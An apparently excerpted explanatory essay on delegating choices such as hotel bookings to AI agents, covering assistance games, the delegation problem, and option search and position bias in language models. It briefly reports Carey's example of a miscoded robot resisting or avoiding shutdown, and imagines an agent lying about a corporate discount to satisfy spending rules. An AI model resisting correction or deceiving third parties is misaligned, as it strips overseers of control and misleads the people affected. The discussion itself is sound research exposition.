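|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 | **0.70** |
| Professional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Mediocre at both | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.69 | **0.69** | 0.64 |
| Professional yet funny | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.01 | **0.70** | 0.66 | 0.54 |

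Suppose the user thinks that only the purely funny and purely professional emails are possible. She would then expect an honest answer to get her the professional one, which scores 0.61 to the funny one's 0.59. She prefers the funny one, so she exaggerates and states 0.90. The agent returns the funny email, worth 0.79 to her. Because she got the email she wanted, she has no reason to suspect that one worth 1.01 was available.

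If she had been honest, she would have got the mediocre email, worth 0.94, which is better than the one she got but not the best. To get the professional yet funny email, she would have had to understate her taste for humour by reporting a weight between about 0.70 and 0.74. The designer penalised that email most heavily, but it is so professional that a lower weight on humour makes up for the penalty. She could work this out only if she knew all four emails and their penalties.

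The agent had considered every email, but the user didn't know about the mixed ones, which affected the instruction she wrote and therefore the result. Immorlica and colleagues allow that she might recognise a good email when she sees it, so she would probably have done better to ask for a few different drafts than to adjust the weight.

### An agent that treats the goal as unknown

So far the principal has sent a message and the agent has acted on it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the agent should instead treat what it has been told or shown as evidence about a goal it doesn't know. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out someone's goals by watching them act, on the assumption that they are simply doing what is best for themselves. The cooperative version is a game between a human and a robot. Both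 receive the same reward,

*R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; *θ*),

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*_H and *a*_R are their actions, and *θ* stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows *θ*. The robot starts with probabilities for its possible values and revises them as it watches what the human does. Because the robot's reward is the human's actual reward, it gains by learning, and the human gains by teaching.

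In the paper's example, a human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth *θ* to her and each staple 1 − *θ*. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. At *θ* = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples, so if she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot, which at first treats every value of *θ* as equally likely, would then infer that *θ* is somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.90 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.10 more.

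A traveller might therefore do well to show an agent informative examples, even if they aren't her favourites. The agent could learn more from a plain hotel she liked and a luxurious one she disliked than from the two best hotels she has stayed in.

The paper also proves that once the robot can't learn anything more, it should treat the average of its remaining beliefs about *θ* as the truth. An agent that never asks anything will therefore search for a hotel that suits an average of the preferences its user might have.

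### When the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses

The main objection, from Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), is that the robot learns the right goal only if its model of what the human might want is correct. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function. In half of those cases, the human's preferences are such that the error leads to a loss of 50. This contributes −2.5 to her expected payoff, and she can gain at most 2, so the game is not worth playing. Telling the faulty robot to shut down doesn't help, because the robot is certain that carrying on is good for her.

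Building in a shutdown command that the robot must obey raises her expected gain to 0.9, but the problem returns if the robot can avoid situations where she could give the command. A hotel search can have a smaller version of the same weakness. If an agent's model covers only price and location, and the traveller turns down a fourth-floor room because of the stairs, the agent may conclude that she wanted something cheaper. Further rejections could make it more confident in the wrong explanation.

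*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes the objection further by proving that no single reward can make an agent meet all five of the standard conditions for accepting correction across the situations it studies. It proposes separate rewards in strict order, so that the agent satisfies the safety rewards before it considers the task. This applies the ranked list of criteria to a case where trade-offs are unwelcome.

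Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded another weakness themselves. Their best solution assumes that the human and the robot can agree in advance how each will behave, which real people and machines can't do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) replaces the agreement with practice, and gives efficient methods by which the two can learn to communicate over repeated interactions. ("Assistance games" is the now common name for this kind of game.)

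Until recently, researchers had solved such games only for very small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, when there were more than 10^400 possible houses. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's own building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

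This doesn't answer Carey's objection. Every possible house was an arrangement of ten known block types, so the assistant's hypotheses always included the right plan, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a traveller might care about.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to ask questions, but language models often don't ask. Laidlaw and colleagues partly attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's responses. Raters usually judge one response at a time, and a question looks less helpful than an answer. When models do ask, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), their questions tend to be generic and safe, and the answers tell them little. The paper values a question by how much it is expected to reduce the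 agent's uncertainty about what the user wants.

A useful question should also be worth the user's effort to answer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against that effort, in tasks that included booking flights and shopping online. The method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, and its advantage was largest when questions took more effort to answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds the same idea into an assistance game and lets users set the penalties themselves, including the penalty for a wrong action.

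For example, suppose an agent has found a quiet room outside the centre and a noisy one in the centre, and thinks the traveller is equally likely to care about quiet or about location. The quiet room is worth 90 to her if she cares about quiet and 50 if she cares about location. The central room is worth 40 and 80. If the agent doesn't ask, it books the quiet room, which is worth 70 on average. If it asks first, she gets a room worth 90 or 80, an average of 85. Asking adds 15 on average, so the agent should ask if the inconvenience of answering is less than 15 on the same scale.

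Suppose an agent booking a room has found only noisy ones in the centre, and one of them is the best whatever the principal cares about. Asking her what she cares about can't change which of these rooms it books. If the agent considers only the rooms it has already found, it will see no value in asking and won't ask, even though her answer might have led it to look outside the centre.

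## Setting which options the agent may choose

An agent may understand exactly what the traveller wants and still prefer to book something else. In the six-room example, the traveller limited the harm this could do by deciding in advance which rooms she would accept, but every room in that example was free.

Someone who asks an agent to book a room usually doesn't know which rooms are free. A strict limit on what the agent may book may therefore leave her without a room, while a loose one lets the agent book a bad room. Economists call choosing this limit the delegation problem. They have found that she can do quite well without ever seeing the options the agent passed over.

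### Holmström's delegation problem

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) summarises work published in 1984 by the economist Bengt Holmström, who first analysed the problem. The agent picks a number, such as an amount to spend, and only the agent knows the circumstances that make one number better than another. The principal can't pay the agent more for a better choice and can only announce which numbers she permits. The agent then picks its favourite among them.

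For example, suppose the right amount to spend on a hotel is equally likely to be any amount from €100 to €200, and only the agent knows it. The agent always wants to spend €20 more than the right amount. The traveller's loss is the square of the difference between the right amount and what the agent spends, so without a limit she always loses 400. Her best cap is €180, which lowers the average loss to about 293. The cap makes the agent spend too little when the right amount is above €180, but this adds less to her average loss than the overspending it prevents would.

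In this example, the best cap is €200 minus the agent's bias. If the bias is €50, the cap is €150 and the agent always spends that amount, so it has no discretion. Holmström found more generally that a principal should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to hers, at least when she permits a single unbroken range. Later work found exceptions when the best rule leaves gaps in the permitted range.

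### Why forbid an option that is better than nothing?

Every number is available in Holmström's model, but an agent booking a hotel can only choose rooms that are vacant. Armstrong and Vickers (2010) studied a principal who can check the option the agent chooses but doesn't know which other options were available.

Their original example was a regulator deciding which company mergers to allow. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one merger would raise profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, while another would raise profits by 5 and benefit consumers by 4. The regulator wants the highest combined gain for the company and consumers, so it prefers the second merger, which totals 9, to the first, which totals 6. If it allows any merger with a positive total, the company will propose the first because it is more profitable. If it allows only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the company has to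 propose the second. The regulator therefore does better with a test that differs from its goal. But if only the first merger is possible, the stricter test blocks a gain of 6.

The six rooms involve the same trade-off. Suppose each room is available with probability one half, independently of the others. The misaligned agent finds every available room and books its favourite among those the traveller accepts. Having no room is worth 0 to her.

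| Lowest value she accepts | Rooms that qualify, the agent's favourite first | Expected value to her | Chance of no room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 50 | 50% |
| 80 | B, A | 65 | 25% |
| 70 | C, B, A | 67.5 | 12.5% |
| 50 | C, D, B, A | 63.75 | 6.3% |
| No minimum | E, C, D, B, A, F | 46.9 | 1.6% |

With a minimum of 80, for instance, she gets B half the time and A a quarter of the time, for an expected value of 40 + 25 = 65. If she could see every free room and pick for herself, she would expect 82.8. No limit on the agent's options can achieve that, but a minimum of 70 gets her 82% of it, even with an agent that would choose E over everything else.

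She should refuse room D, even though it is worth 50 and having no room is worth 0, because the agent then has to look further down its own ranking, to B and then A, from which she expects 65. She should permit a room only if it is worth more than what she expects to get by refusing it. She should therefore permit C, which is worth 70, and refuse D and E. No other set of permitted rooms does better than A, B and C.

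Armstrong and Vickers prove that whenever the agent sometimes has more than one option, the principal should forbid some that would benefit her. She loses almost nothing by refusing an option that barely benefits her, and the agent may then choose a much better one. If she doesn't care about the agent's own payoff, she should also require a higher payoff for herself from the options the agent likes best, because refusing those leaves it more alternatives to fall back on.

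Under fairly general conditions, the rule should be stricter when the agent has more options. If each room were free 90% of the time, the traveller should accept only A. If each were free 20% of the time, she should accept anything worth at least 50. To her, a room the agent fails to find is the same as a room that isn't free. So an agent that searches badly needs a looser rule, even though its poor search gives her no reason to trust its preferences.

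### A guarantee that holds whatever the agent wants

The best limit for the six rooms depends on how the agent ranks them. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how well a principal can do without knowing that ranking. In their main model, the agent examines an agreed number of candidates, drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes one. The principal sees only that candidate and either accepts it or gets nothing. They proved that she can set a minimum value that, however the agent ranks the candidates, gets her on average at least half of what she would get by choosing her favourite from all the candidates the agent examined.

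The minimum that works is the median value of the best candidate, which is the level that at least one candidate reaches half the time. Call it *θ*, let *x*_i be the value of candidate *i* to the principal, and write (*x*_i − *θ*)⁺ for the amount by which the candidate exceeds *θ*, or zero if it doesn't. Leaving aside ties at exactly *θ*, the proof compares two bounds:

E[value of the best candidate] ≤ *θ* + Σ E[(*x*_i − *θ*)⁺]

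E[what the principal gets] ≥ ½*θ* + ½ Σ E[(*x*_i − *θ*)⁺]

The upper bound holds because the best candidate can't exceed *θ* by more than the sum of all the excesses. For the lower bound, at least one candidate qualifies half the time, and the principal then gets at least *θ*. She also gets some of the excess. For any given candidate, there is at least a 50% chance that none of the others qualifies. If only that candidate qualifies, the agent has no other acceptable candidate to propose, so the principal gets its full value. The agent's preferences matter only when several candidates qualify, and the lower bound includes no excess from those cases.

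Kleinberg and Kleinberg took the argument from a problem about gambling. A gambler must take or refuse each prize before seeing the next, while a prophet knows all the prizes in advance. A gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold can expect at least half as much as the prophet. If the candidates are ranked from the agent's most preferred to least preferred, the agent likewise proposes the first one above the principal's minimum.

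The guarantee also covers the six rooms, because a second model in the paper allows for known options that may be unavailable. For these rooms, any level between 80 and 100 is a median. A minimum of 90 admits only room A and gets the traveller 50, which is more than half of 82.8 but well below the 67.5 she could get with a minimum of 70. The median is a safe choice for someone who knows nothing about the agent's tastes, but it may not be the best.

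In some cases, she can get little more than half of what she would expect if she chose for herself. Suppose the agent always finds plenty of ordinary rooms worth 1 to her, and one time in 1,000 it also finds a room worth 1,000, which it likes less. Choosing for herself, she would get about 2 on average. If she accepts ordinary rooms, the agent always proposes one and she gets 1. If she accepts only the exceptional room, she also gets 1 on average. When the agent's tastes are unrelated to hers rather than opposed, the guarantee rises to about 63%, or to nearly 75% if there are many candidates and she can also see how much the agent values its proposal.

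The guarantee promises the traveller half the value of the best room the agent *examined*, so if the agent looked at three poor rooms, she may get half the value of a poor room. To set the minimum, she also needs to know how many rooms the agent examined. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing that number matters more than knowing how good the proposal is for the agent.

Checking whether a room is free may also cost something, such as the price of a telephone call to a guesthouse. The paper then subtracts from each room's value the cost of checking divided by the chance that the room is free. For example, a room worth 80 that costs 5 to check and is free half the time counts as 80 − 5/0.5 = 70. Setting a minimum on these adjusted values again guarantees the principal half of what she could get by searching herself, after the costs of checking.

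### When options disappear before the agent can compare them

Hotel rooms usually stay on sale long enough for an agent to compare them, but an apartment in a popular city might not. In *Delegated online search*, Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that sees options one at a time and must propose or discard each before seeing the next. The agent can make only one proposal, and if the principal rejects it, both get nothing.

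Their example has two rounds. The option in round 1 is always worth 3 to the agent, and it is worth 8 to the principal a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The option in round 2 is always worth 4 to the principal, and it is worth 16 to the agent a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. If the principal searched for herself, she would take the 8 when it came up and otherwise wait for the 4, for an average of 5.

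If she accepts everything in round 2, the agent always waits, because a one-in-four chance of 16 is worth more to it than a certain 3. She then gets 4. Her best rule is to accept the 8 in round 1 and, in round 2, only the option that the agent values at 2. The agent then has no reason to pass up the 8, and she averages 4.25. She has to refuse an option that is good for her because the hope of getting it makes the agent wait. If she couldn't see how much the agent valued each proposal, she couldn't apply this rule and would get at most 4.

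The guarantee of one half therefore disappears. By accepting proposals only in the most promising of *n* rounds, the principal can always secure 1/*n* of what she would get by searching herself. In the worst cases she can't do much better, but those cases are extreme. With ten rounds, the agent's payoffs in the proof differ by a factor of up to 10³⁶. If the agent can look ahead *k* rounds, or make *k* proposals, the guarantee improves to roughly *k*/*n*. An apartment hunter could therefore ask the agent to send several apartments as they appear, rather than only its favourite.

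### Approval is weaker than a rule

All these results assume that the principal keeps to her rule, which is difficult in practice. Suppose the traveller sets no minimum and instead approves each booking. The agent proposes room E, worth 30. She can't see what else is free, and she approves if refusing would leave her without a room. An agent that expects this will propose E whenever it can, and her expected value falls from 67.5 to 46.9, the same as with no limit. A purchase prompt like those Muse and Dots use still protects her from a booking that is worse than no booking.

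*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this kind of approval. A principal and an agent each investigate a set of projects, and either may fail to learn what the projects are worth. If the principal learns, she picks the one she prefers. If only the agent learns, the principal approves whatever it recommends, because she might do worse by picking blindly, and so the agent has real authority. Aghion and Tirole add that a principal with too many decisions to review will approve many poor ones.

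They also found that more careful review can discourage an agent from investigating, because the agent expects to be overruled more often. Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the agent's favourite is worth 60 to her on average. If she learns the values 20% of the time and the agent does so 50% of the time, she expects 20 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 44, before subtracting the effort she spends. If giving up her right to overrule the agent raised its rate to 80%, she would expect 0.8 × 60 = 48 without investigating herself. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument is about people who care whether their own project goes ahead. A language model agent might search just as hard when it expects a veto, although a company that pays for the agent's computing time could have its own reasons to cut the search short.

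Armstrong and Vickers similarly conclude that when searching takes effort, the principal may need to permit some options that are slightly bad for her so that the agent has enough reason to look.

### Spending caps, approved sellers and prohibitions

A traveller can't normally tell an agent to book only rooms worth at least 70 to her, because that value is her own private judgement. She has to set the limit using something she can check, such as the price. A spending cap prevents very large losses, and if her bank enforces it, it holds even if the agent tries to exceed it. But price is only one part of a room's value. Suppose that room A is the only one that costs more than €150. A cap of €150 then rules out her best room but still lets the agent book room E, so her expected value is 43.75, which is lower than with no limit.

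A list of approved hotels or sellers can reflect quality as well as price. If her list included only the hotels with rooms A, B and C, it would have the same effect as a minimum of 70. However, she can only list sellers she has heard of, so the agent is not allowed to choose an excellent guesthouse that is new to her, even if it finds one.

Approval is most useful for actions that are rare, expensive or hard to undo, because the principal can then give each request some attention. For other actions, Aghion and Tirole describe a middle course in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can reverse the decision at a cost. For example, the agent might book any room with free cancellation, and the traveller would have to check the booking before the cancellation deadline.

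Aghion and Tirole recommend prohibiting an option outright when the principal knows in advance that it would hurt her and benefit the agent. Such an option does direct harm, and it also gives the agent less reason to search for a better one, since the agent can always fall back on it. If the principal can discover the harm only later, they recommend that she keep a veto.

The companies that make AI models also set limits. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. An agent may therefore choose only options that OpenAI, the developer and the user all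 allow. A traveller can forbid her agent to use a particular website, but she can't authorise something OpenAI has prohibited.

Within those boundaries, the Spec relies heavily on judgment. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October revision, OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't mention. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found them similar in philosophy and practice, but objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

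Unlike the economists' acceptance rule, which protects the principal because it doesn't depend on the agent's values, guidance about side effects protects her only if the agent has learned to apply it well.

### Where the theory fails

The theory assumes that the principal can tell what a proposed option is worth. Armstrong and Vickers allow the outcome to be uncertain, but the principal and the agent must know the same things about the option when the agent chooses it. A traveller can check a room's price, but she can't judge street noise from a photograph. Suppose she misjudges room E as worth 70, so that it now passes her minimum. E is the agent's favourite, and the agent doesn't propose rooms at random, so she gets E whenever it is free. Her expected value drops from 67.5 to 48.75.

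The principal also has to know roughly how good the available options are. If the traveller accepts only room A because she believes each room is free 90% of the time, and the true figure is 20%, her expected value is 20 when it could have been about 42. Her past bookings won't tell her the median value of the best available room, because she never sees the rooms the agent passed over. She can, however, count how often the agent finds nothing acceptable. If it proposes a room whenever one qualifies and fails half the time, her minimum is at the median. Few travellers would want to learn this by going without a room half the time. If having no room is worth −100 to her rather than 0, the best minimum for the six rooms falls from 70 to 50.

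Harmful options that nobody listed are a more serious problem for AI agents. A true minimum value would exclude them because it applies to whatever the agent proposes, whereas caps and prohibitions cover only the features someone thought to mention. For example, an agent told to spend less than €150 and avoid shared bathrooms could get a cheap room by falsely claiming that the traveller works for a company with a discount. The room would meet both rules, and she might approve it without knowing how the agent got the price. She could prevent this by permitting only a short list of actions, such as searching, comparing and paying the advertised price, but that would also stop the agent from honestly asking a hotel for a discount.

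## Getting the agent to find the right options

The traveller's minimum of 70 helps only if the agent finds rooms worth at least 70. In the six-room example, where each room is free half the time, she averaged 67.5 with that minimum, but only because the agent found every free room. If the agent overlooks each free room half the time, her average falls to about 47. Lowering the minimum to 50 recovers only about two points, so to do much better she needs an agent that finds more rooms.

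### Recalling options and searching for them

A language model agent can suggest a hotel that appeared in its training data, or it can find one with a search tool. Relying on training data favours hotels that many people have written about and rules out any guesthouse that opened after the data was collected.

Even when an agent looks everything up, the options it finds depend on what the model associates with the request, because those associations shape its search queries. A search can find a new guesthouse, but an agent that reads "somewhere to stay" and searches for "hotels near the conference centre" may never see that guesthouse or a room in a university residence.

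The search tool then has to match the query to a page. Many tools use embedding models, which turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* that these models do worse when the relevant information comes late in a passage. If a guesthouse's page opens with the history of the building and mentions its silent courtyard rooms at the end, a search for quiet rooms could miss the guesthouse.

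Agents also read comparison articles. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* tested 19 techniques that writers use to influence readers, across 10 kinds of consumer product and 7 models, and found that every model's rankings were susceptible to them. This mainly affects how an agent scores options, but it also affects which options the agent considers if it opens only the hotels an article recommends.

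Looking also costs something, such as computing time or a telephone call. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, modelled consumers who arrive one after another, pay to check whether a firm meets their needs, and leave their results for the next consumer to see. In the simplest version, a single check settles the matter, and each consumer should give every firm the score

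value of a suitable option − price − (cost of a check ÷ estimated chance that the firm is suitable).

She should check the firms from the highest score down, buy from the first suitable one, and ignore any whose score isn't positive. The last term is the same adjustment that Kleinberg and Kleinberg made for rooms that might not be free.

Suppose a suitable room is worth 100 and costs 80, and a check costs 4. A guesthouse is worth checking only if its estimated chance of being suitable is above 20%. If the first few travellers to check it are hard to please, the estimate may fall to 15%, which gives a score of 20 − 4/0.15 = −6.7. Nobody checks the guesthouse again, so the estimate never recovers, even if the guesthouse would suit 60% of travellers. If agents cut the cost of a check to 1, the score rises to 13.3 and travellers start checking it again.

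Lucier and colleagues prove that cheaper checks improve both the market's information about firms and consumers' gains in the long run. More thorough checks can make both worse if the market records only whether a firm passed, because a guesthouse that failed for being full then looks the same as one that failed for being noisy.

### Which options come to people's minds

People can't consider everything either. Psychologists call the step before choosing "option generation". *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* distinguishes it from listing everything one could do, such as standing on one's head or buying seven cans of tomatoes. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed the research in *How we know what not to think* and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

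"Generally" matters here because an option that is usually good may be bad today. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people to imagine they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had quickly rejected. Finally, they rated how much they liked each food in general and how well it suited the restrictions.

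Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% were below it. For suitability, 49% were above the midpoint and 33% were below it. Of the foods people finally chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability and about 3% were below it. People seem to have thought of foods they usually like, then picked one that suited the restrictions. In a later experiment, general liking predicted which foods came to mind better than how often people ate them did.

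A more artificial experiment separated the two steps completely. People learned how many points each month of the year was worth, and then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The researchers stressed that the points were irrelevant, but months with more points were still somewhat more likely to come to mind. After a month came to mind, its points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it. The effect on what came to mind was small, and it disappeared when every month was worth a loss of points instead of a gain.

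This habit usually saves effort. Morris and colleagues simulated a choice among 1,000 actions, in which evaluating an action took 1 unit of time and carrying one out took 25. When past value was a useful but imperfect guide, the best strategy was to evaluate between 2 and 12 actions that had done well before. People in the experiments typically reported considering between 2 and 4. The habit works badly when the situation is unusual. A human travel agent who has put hundreds of conference guests in chain hotels will probably think of chain hotels first, and may choose carefully among them without considering a guesthouse, even if the traveller would have been happier in one.

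*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018) looked at how frequency and value combine. The researchers invented a hobby called "flubbing" and showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 others had spent on it, with a health grade for each amount. Some people learned that flubbing was healthy and others that it was harmful. When asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind, people gave answers that averaged 60 if flubbing was healthy and 34 if it was harmful. Their estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 49 and 41.

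A model that multiplies an option's frequency by its goodness fitted the answers better than one that adds them. If the two are multiplied, an excellent option is unlikely to come to mind if it is very rare, and a bad option is unlikely to come to mind even if it is common. For a traveller, the worry is missing the rare, excellent option.

In later work, Mills and Phillips ran seven experiments on what comes to mind when people think of categories such as zoo animals and vegetables. Nautilus' *Why did that come to mind* reports that frequency and liking did not fully explain the results. Morality also plays a part. Phillips and Cushman asked people what a character in a difficult situation could possibly do, and gave half of them only 1.5 seconds to answer. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* explains that people with no time to reflect tend to treat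 immoral actions as impossible. A human travel agent, for example, might never think of claiming a false company discount.

### Do language models favour the same kinds of option?

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, ran similar experiments on GPT-4. They asked the model for the average amount of something, such as hours of television watched in a day, then the ideal amount, then the first number that came to mind. For 24 of 36 quantities, the third answer was on the ideal side of the average. They took this as evidence that the model leans towards what it treats as good.

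This result is weaker than it looks because GPT-4's "first number" was close to 3 for most of the quantities, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. Most of the ideals were lower than the averages, so a small number is usually on the same side of the average as the ideal, whatever the question. A program that always answered 3 would have been on that side for 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4.

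Their second experiment is more convincing. They gave GPT-4 100 amounts of time spent on an invented hobby, "glubbing", drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. When they described glubbing as healthy and gave higher amounts better grades, GPT-4's first number averaged 46.7. When they described it as harmful and gave higher amounts worse grades, it averaged 36.5. Without grades, or with random ones, the average did not shift significantly. So the value of an option affected what the model produced, though much more clearly when glubbing was described as harmful.

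Even if models share the human tendency, they may not share human ideals. In the first experiment, the size of GPT-4's lean on each quantity was essentially uncorrelated with the size of people's lean (−0.02), although the many answers near 3 make that comparison hard to interpret.

In a newer paper, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions tend to give the same answer over and over, which may explain the 3s. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told to avoid 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls.

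The model could still describe the variety it failed to produce. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the answers and the target using total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For example, always answering A when the target is 70% A gives a distance of 0.3. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call. It fell to 0.03 when the model gave a whole list of examples, or the probabilities themselves, in a single call.

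The problem seems to come largely from training models to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues could compare versions with and without this training in three model families, and the version with it did worse in all three. In a family whose intermediate versions are public, each further stage of the training made the results worse. Models newer than GPT-4o may vary their answers more, but a traveller who asks an agent for a hotel in ten separate conversations shouldn't assume that the ten suggestions are independent.

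### Opening a listing and choosing it

Most hotel bookings involve a page of search results, and an agent can treat a listing unfairly at two points. It may hardly consider the listing because it doesn't open it, or it may open the listing and then rate it lower because of its position in the results.

In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. They varied the models' reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before it acts. The agents searched more extensively than people did. They were also less likely to open listings further down the page, though this effect was smaller than it was for people. Unlike people, they were least likely to open listings in the middle.

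A booking site may list better hotels first, so an agent that favours the top of the page isn't necessarily making a mistake. Neglecting the middle is harder to justify, because those hotels rank above the ones at the bottom. Wadi and Ma compare the pattern to a known weakness of language models, which tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text.

When the agents chose among listings, position mattered mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one, so a traveller who can adjust this setting should probably raise it. But comparing hotels more carefully doesn't help with any the agent never opened.

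*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had found a year earlier that position had large effects on shopping agents, and that these effects varied between models. The two results are compatible if the earlier agents reasoned less, though the models and shopping tasks also differed. The earlier paper adds that an agent's behaviour can change when its developer upgrades the model, so a traveller who has learned what her agent tends to miss may have to learn it again.

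### Why a less certain agent may look further

An agent also needs a reason to keep looking. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) showed that a principal can do better with an agent that is less sure than she is about which option is best.

Suppose one of two hotels will suit the traveller, and she is 70% sure that it is the first. The right hotel is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, both to her and to the agent. Finding out which is right lowers the agent's payoff by 0.35 but doesn't affect hers. An agent that shares her beliefs has an expected payoff of 0.70 if it books the first hotel at once, and 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 if it finds out first. It therefore books at once, and she expects it to be right 70% of the time. An agent that is only 60% sure of the first hotel has an expected payoff of 0.60 from booking at once, so it finds out first and always books the right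 one.

In this version, the agent either learns everything or nothing, so no agent serves her better than one that thinks the two hotels equally likely. Ilinov and colleagues then let the agent decide what to investigate and how thoroughly, at a cost proportional to how much it reduces its uncertainty. Complete uncertainty now has a drawback, because the agent spends too much of its effort on hotels that the traveller has good reason to doubt. If she gives the first hotel probability *p*, her ideal agent gives it

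√*p* / (√*p* + √(1 − *p*)).

For *p* = 0.7, that is about 0.60. The ideal agent leans the same way as she does, but less strongly.

The ideal agent may also consider more hotels than an agent that shares the traveller's beliefs. This can happen with two hotels, but it is easier to see with three. Suppose the traveller gives A a 70% chance of being the right hotel, B 20% and C 10%. The table compares three agents, using the paper's formulas and a cost of information of about 0.62 per nat (a unit of uncertainty). The last column averages the three before it, weighted by the traveller's beliefs.

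| Agent's starting beliefs (A, B, C) | Hotels considered | Right if A is best | Right if B is best | Right if C is best | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% (same as hers) | 2 | 98% | 31% | 0% | 75% |
| 52%, 28%, 20% | 3 | 91% | 61% | 35% | 79% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 3 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The agent that shares her beliefs thinks C is so unlikely to be the best hotel that it isn't worth investigating, so it never books C. The second agent investigates C. It makes more mistakes than the first when A is best, but more than makes up for them when B or C is best. The third agent also considers all three hotels but does worse than the first, so considering more options isn't enough by itself.

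Ilinov and colleagues prove that the ideal agent always considers at least as many options as one that shares the principal's beliefs. They also find that the principal never gains by forbidding an option in this model. Forbidding room D helped the traveller earlier because the agent ranked the options differently than she did. Here the agent wants what the principal wants but doesn't look hard enough.

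The paper is a theoretical study of human experts, who put in the effort themselves. Effort may not deter a language model agent, but a limit on its computing budget could have a similar effect. In the model, the agent also knows the full list of hotels from the start, so the model explains why an agent might not bother to investigate C but not why it might never have heard of C.

Still, the result suggests that people should be careful about what they tell an agent. A traveller who writes "it'll probably be the Grand, but have a look around" may pass on her confidence in the Grand along with her preferences. She could instead describe what she wants without mentioning the Grand.

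### Ways to widen the search

The simplest remedy is to ask for several options in one request. Jang and colleagues found that a single request for a list recovered almost all of the variety lost by asking the same question repeatedly. However, they told the model what distribution to match. An agent looking for hotels has no such target, so its list of five could still consist of five well-known chains. The traveller can reduce this risk by saying how the options should differ, for example by asking for one guesthouse, one apartment and one place at least 20 minutes from the centre. She is better off keeping the list fairly short, because the agent is more likely to misjudge an option when it has more to compare.

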